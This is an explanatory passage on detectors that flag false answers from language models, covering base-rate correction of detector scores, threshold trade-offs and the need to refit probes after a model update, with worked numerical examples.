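A detector trained on equal numbers of true and false answers overstates the probability that an answer is false when false answers are rarer in use. If only 5% are false in use, dividing the odds by 19 corrects this, provided that true and false answers each look the same to the detector as they did in training. A score of 0.9, for example, means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 19, or a probability of 0.32.

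A stricter threshold makes alarms more reliable but misses more errors. Suppose it lowers the detection rate from 80% to 40% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 1%. With 50 false answers in 1,000, the detector raises 20 correct alarms and about 10 wrong ones, so roughly two thirds of its alarms are correct. Whether a real detector can reach such a low false-alarm rate depends on the few true answers it scores highest, which have little effect on the AUROC. A company therefore has to measure performance at the threshold it plans to use.

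### After a model update

Changing a model's weights changes its hidden states and gradients, so an old probe may no longer work. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, describe ordinary probes as specific to one language model. *Grounding Probes* adds that each of its probes is also tied to one layer and one numerical precision, so storing the same weights at lower precision to save memory could require a new probe. Grad Detect's stored prototypes come from one model's gradients, so they would also need to be recomputed if the weights changed.

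Refitting a simple probe takes little data and computation. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got good results with 160 labeled questions, and with 2,560 they matched the results from the full training set of about 48,500. Training took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. Most of the computation went into running the models to collect hidden states. For a truthfulness detector, someone also has to label the new model's answers. A probe on a separate model that reads the answers avoids part of this work, since that model's hidden states don't change when the main model does, but the probe still needs testing on the new model's answers.

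The threshold may need adjustment even if the detector works as well as before. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false answers and flags 20% of true ones. If an update reduces the rate of false answers from 10% to 5%, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 31% to 17%.
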